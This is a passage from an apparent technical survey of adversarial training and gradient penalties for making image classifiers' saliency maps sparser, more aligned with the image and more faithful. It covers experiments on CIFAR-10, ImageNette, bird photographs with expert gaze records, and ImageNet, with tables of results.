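The penalty makes the gradients sparser, but not very sparse. Lunk and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The gradients' Hoyer index was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the total-variation objective. Gaussian noise of the same dimension has an index of about 0.21. In a larger network for ImageNet trained at 1/255, most gradient entries were extremely close to zero, but very few were exactly zero. An explicit ℓ1 penalty doesn't necessarily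 make gradients sparser. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found fewer near-zero entries with it than with adversarial training.

In these experiments sparsity grows with ε, while the theorem concerns ε shrinking to zero. These results are compatible because in the theorem the amount of data grows as ε shrinks. With a fixed dataset, letting ε go to zero just gives ordinary training, so the image experiments don't test the theorem. A smaller experiment on the two-dimensional data did follow the theorem's scaling, with n from 100 to 10,000 and ε = 2.5·n^(−1/3). At every n, the sum of the gradient and weight decay terms was orders of magnitude smaller than after ordinary training.

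### Designed penalties on ImageNette

Gong and colleagues chose penalties to produce the saliency maps they wanted, then trained on the matching perturbations. In their main experiment, they trained an EfficientNet-B0 classifier on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. They computed each perturbation in one step with the closed forms given earlier. The images were normalised, so ε = 0.01 in the ℓ1 rows is a hundredth of a standard deviation of the pixel values.

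Besides accuracy and the Gini index, they report DiffROAR, which measures whether a saliency map ranks pixels in a useful order.

1. Use the map to rank the pixels of every image.
2. Make one copy of the dataset without the top k% of the pixels and another without the bottom k%.
3. Train a new ResNet-34 on each copy.
4. Subtract the accuracy without the top pixels from the accuracy without the bottom ones.

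A higher score means the top pixels carried more information about the class. Gong and colleagues average the score over nine values of k, from 10 to 90, and three random starts.

| Penalty | DiffROAR (points) | Gini index (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 | 46.53 | 89.04 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.01 | 2.95 | 56.73 | 90.46 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.05 | 2.12 | 62.04 | 84.13 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.10 | 1.97 | 65.53 | 78.85 |
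| Groups, ε = 0.10 | 2.57 | 50.07 | 86.83 |
| Groups, ε = 0.50 | 1.32 | 49.15 | 87.57 |
| Groups, ε = 1.00 | 0.40 | 52.70 | 83.80 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.01 | 2.60 | 57.10 | 87.72 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 3.24 | 57.35 | 87.67 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.10 | 3.14 | 54.44 | 87.19 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.05, ε₂ = 0.01 | 2.31 | 60.05 | 84.59 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.05, ε₂ = 0.05 | 2.11 | 61.84 | 84.69 |
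| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.05, ε₂ = 0.10 | 2.17 | 60.25 | 84.54 |

The ordinary network's saliency map is as concentrated as one in which 53% of the entries are equal and the rest are zero. The strongest ℓ1 penalty lowers that share to 34% but also lowers accuracy by ten points. The weakest ℓ1 penalty makes the map much sparser and raises accuracy slightly.

As the ℓ1 penalty gets stronger, the maps get sparser but their DiffROAR scores fall. The sparsest map scores 1.97, barely above the ordinary network's 1.81. The map from the strongest group penalty scores only 0.40, although it is sparser than the ordinary one by the Gini index. That index treats every pixel separately, so it doesn't measure the patchwise sparsity this penalty is meant to produce. The ranking of the penalties is uncertain because the largest gain over the ordinary network is 1.43 points and the table gives no error bars.

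A second experiment used artificial images with two known regions, one showing where the object is and a smaller one identifying its class. Gong and colleagues scored each map on how well it picked out the identifying region. The ℓ1 penalty raised recall from 44% to 65% and precision from 16% to 31%, and the group and elastic-net penalties did about as well. This is good evidence that the penalties shift the map towards informative pixels, but weaker evidence that they make it more faithful to the network. If the network relied on the object's location, a faithful map would highlight the region that shows the location.

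The maps also became more repeatable. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts, with about 10% of the training images replaced. The two networks' maps resembled each other more after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and most of all with the elastic net. The maps also changed less when an attacker altered the image to change them.

### Adding the penalty directly

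Training on perturbed images and adding the penalty to the loss have the same first-order objective, but in Gong and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on perturbed images had structured saliency maps, while those trained with the explicit penalty had noisy ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the difficulty of optimising a loss that contains its own gradient.

They support this with example images but report no Gini index or accuracy for the penalised networks, so it is hard to say how general the failure is. The penalty may have been too weak, or the training settings may have suited only ordinary losses. The failure is unlikely to come from the difficulty ReLUs cause for double backpropagation, because EfficientNet normally uses SiLU, which is smooth.

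Other researchers have obtained structured maps from an explicit penalty. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the penalty λ‖g‖₂², for λ from 10⁴ to 10⁷. Features of the image became visible in the maps of the more robust networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalised transformer had its largest gradients along the image's edges. Explicit penalties can therefore work, at least when training starts from a network that already classifies well, as it did in both cases.

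Comparing the final ‖g‖₁ of Gong and colleagues' two kinds of network would help explain their result. If the explicit penalty reached an equally small norm and the map was still noisy, a small norm isn't what gives a map its structure, and the perturbed images would have to contribute something else, such as their effect on curvature. If the norm stayed large, the optimiser failed to minimise the penalty.

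Two of their other comparisons suggest that the details of the perturbation matter. Random Gaussian noise, used instead of the adversarial perturbation, made the maps only slightly cleaner. With the ℓ1 penalty, computing the perturbation in seven steps gave less sparse maps than computing it in one, although more steps should come closer to the true worst case. With the elastic net, seven steps gave sparser maps. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the elastic net's smooth cost function, which makes the search for δ easier.

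### Matching where experts look

Gong and colleagues also tried to make saliency maps agree with human attention. They used photographs of 200 kinds of birds, with records of where experts looked when identifying them. Each pixel's weight in the penalty depended on how much attention it received. The table gives the percentage overlap between the most important pixels in the saliency map and the most viewed pixels.

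| Strength ε | Overlap, top 5% of pixels | Overlap, top 10% | Accuracy | Top 5% with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.42 | 41.81 | 67.58 | 33.42 |
| 0.1 | 35.07 | 42.99 | 67.50 | 32.92 |
| 0.5 | 38.74 | 45.60 | 66.56 | 33.52 |
| 1.0 | 42.63 | 47.06 | 66.65 | 34.22 |
| 5.0 | 50.62 | 52.60 | 64.99 | 31.83 |

Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by about 5%, so even the ordinary network's saliency map largely matched the experts' gaze. In the control with an ordinary ℓ2 penalty (last column), adversarial training alone doesn't move the map towards the experts' gaze, so the weights are responsible for the increase.

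A pixel's weight w is half the maximum attention, minus the attention the pixel received, so the most viewed pixels have negative weights. As explained earlier, the conjugate is then infinite, and duality no longer justifies the method. The training still uses the formula δ = 2εwg, up to a rescaling of the gradient. This change maximizes the adversary's objective when the weight is positive, but minimizes it when the weight is negative. The training images are therefore altered to raise the classifier's loss where the experts looked little and to lower it where they looked most.

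The experiment shows that weighted perturbations can reshape a saliency map with a moderate loss of accuracy. It does not show whether the network then identifies birds the way the experts do, because the training rewarded the overlap directly. One could test this by hiding the most viewed pixels and checking whether accuracy falls more for the retrained network than for the ordinary one.

### Why robust maps look like the image

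People often judge a map by whether they can recognise the image in it. Etmann and colleagues measure this with the alignment between the image x and the gradient of a score s,

|⟨x, ∇s⟩|/‖∇s‖₂

For a two-class linear classifier with no constant term, the alignment equals the ℓ2 distance from x to the decision boundary, so a more robust classifier has a better-aligned saliency map.

The same identity partly holds for ReLU networks. Let m be the predicted class's score minus the next-highest score. If the network has no biases, doubling the input doubles m, so ⟨x, ∇m⟩ = m and the alignment of ∇m with x is m/‖∇m‖₂. This ratio is also the first-order estimate of the distance from x to the decision boundary. A gradient penalty reduces ‖∇m‖₂ while the loss keeps m large, so the map must align more closely with the image. Biases can weaken this link by adding a term to the identity, and so can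 using the gradient of a single class score as the map instead of ∇m.

Etmann and colleagues tested this on the ImageNet networks and on 16 MNIST networks, also trained with the squared ℓ2 penalty at different strengths. In both cases the median alignment rose with the median distance to a successful attack, though on MNIST it eventually levelled off. The connection was weaker for individual images.

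None of this requires sparsity, because the penalty was ℓ2 and photographs aren't sparse. Alignment doesn't measure how faithfully a saliency map shows what the network relies on, and Etmann and colleagues warn against equating it with interpretability. A black pixel has the value 0, so it adds nothing to ⟨x, ∇s⟩ even if the network relies on its being black. Alignment also depends on how the image is encoded. An image with pixels (1, 0) and a gradient of (0, 1) has an alignment of 0. If black is instead encoded as 1 and white as 0, the image becomes (0, 1) and the gradient becomes (0, −1), so the alignment is 1, though the classifier gives the same answers.

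### Faithfulness

Gong and colleagues argue that their method makes maps sparser without any loss of fidelity. The usual alternative is to delete the small entries of an ordinary map, which in their tests lowered a fidelity score by 3% to 36%, depending on how many pixels the test removed. A map from adversarial training is the exact gradient of the retrained network, so it loses no fidelity to that network. But retraining changes the network, so the map can't be used to explain the decisions of one already in use.

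A sparse map may not identify the pixels that its own network relies on. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on this using ROAD, which removes the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how fast the network's accuracy falls. The table covers plain gradient maps, on test images that all the compared networks classified correctly.

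| Dataset | Gini index, ordinary / adversarial | ROAD (higher is better) | Output instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 11.03 / 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.20 / 0.23 | 2.33 / 2.55 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 2.74 / 2.88 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the maps became much sparser while the ROAD score stayed almost the same. Integrated gradients did better, with their ROAD score rising from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, though it fell from 0.32 to 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST. So adversarial training sometimes improves faithfulness, but the gain in sparsity doesn't predict the gain in faithfulness. On ImageNette, smoothing an early layer of the adversarially trained network with a Gaussian filter raised the plain gradient's ROAD score from 0.13 to 0.19, with hardly any change in sparsity.

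These scores are hard to compare between networks because, as Gong and colleagues point out, removal tests depend on a network's confidence as well as its map. DiffROAR partly avoids this by training new networks of one type, but it then measures how much information the pixels contain, and the original network may not have used that information.

The last column of the table divides the change in a map by the change in the network's scores, under noise that leaves the predicted class the same. By this measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable on all three datasets, although the maps themselves changed less under random noise. This can happen because an adversarially trained network's scores also change less under noise, which shrinks the denominator. The higher ratio is therefore only weak evidence that the maps are worse.

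Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, without telling them which network each map came from. The students rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that a map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for adversarial training with smoothing. Their trust in the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. The students could judge whether a map looked sensible but not whether it was faithful. They trusted the adversarially trained networks more, even though those networks were about 10 points less accurate on both datasets.
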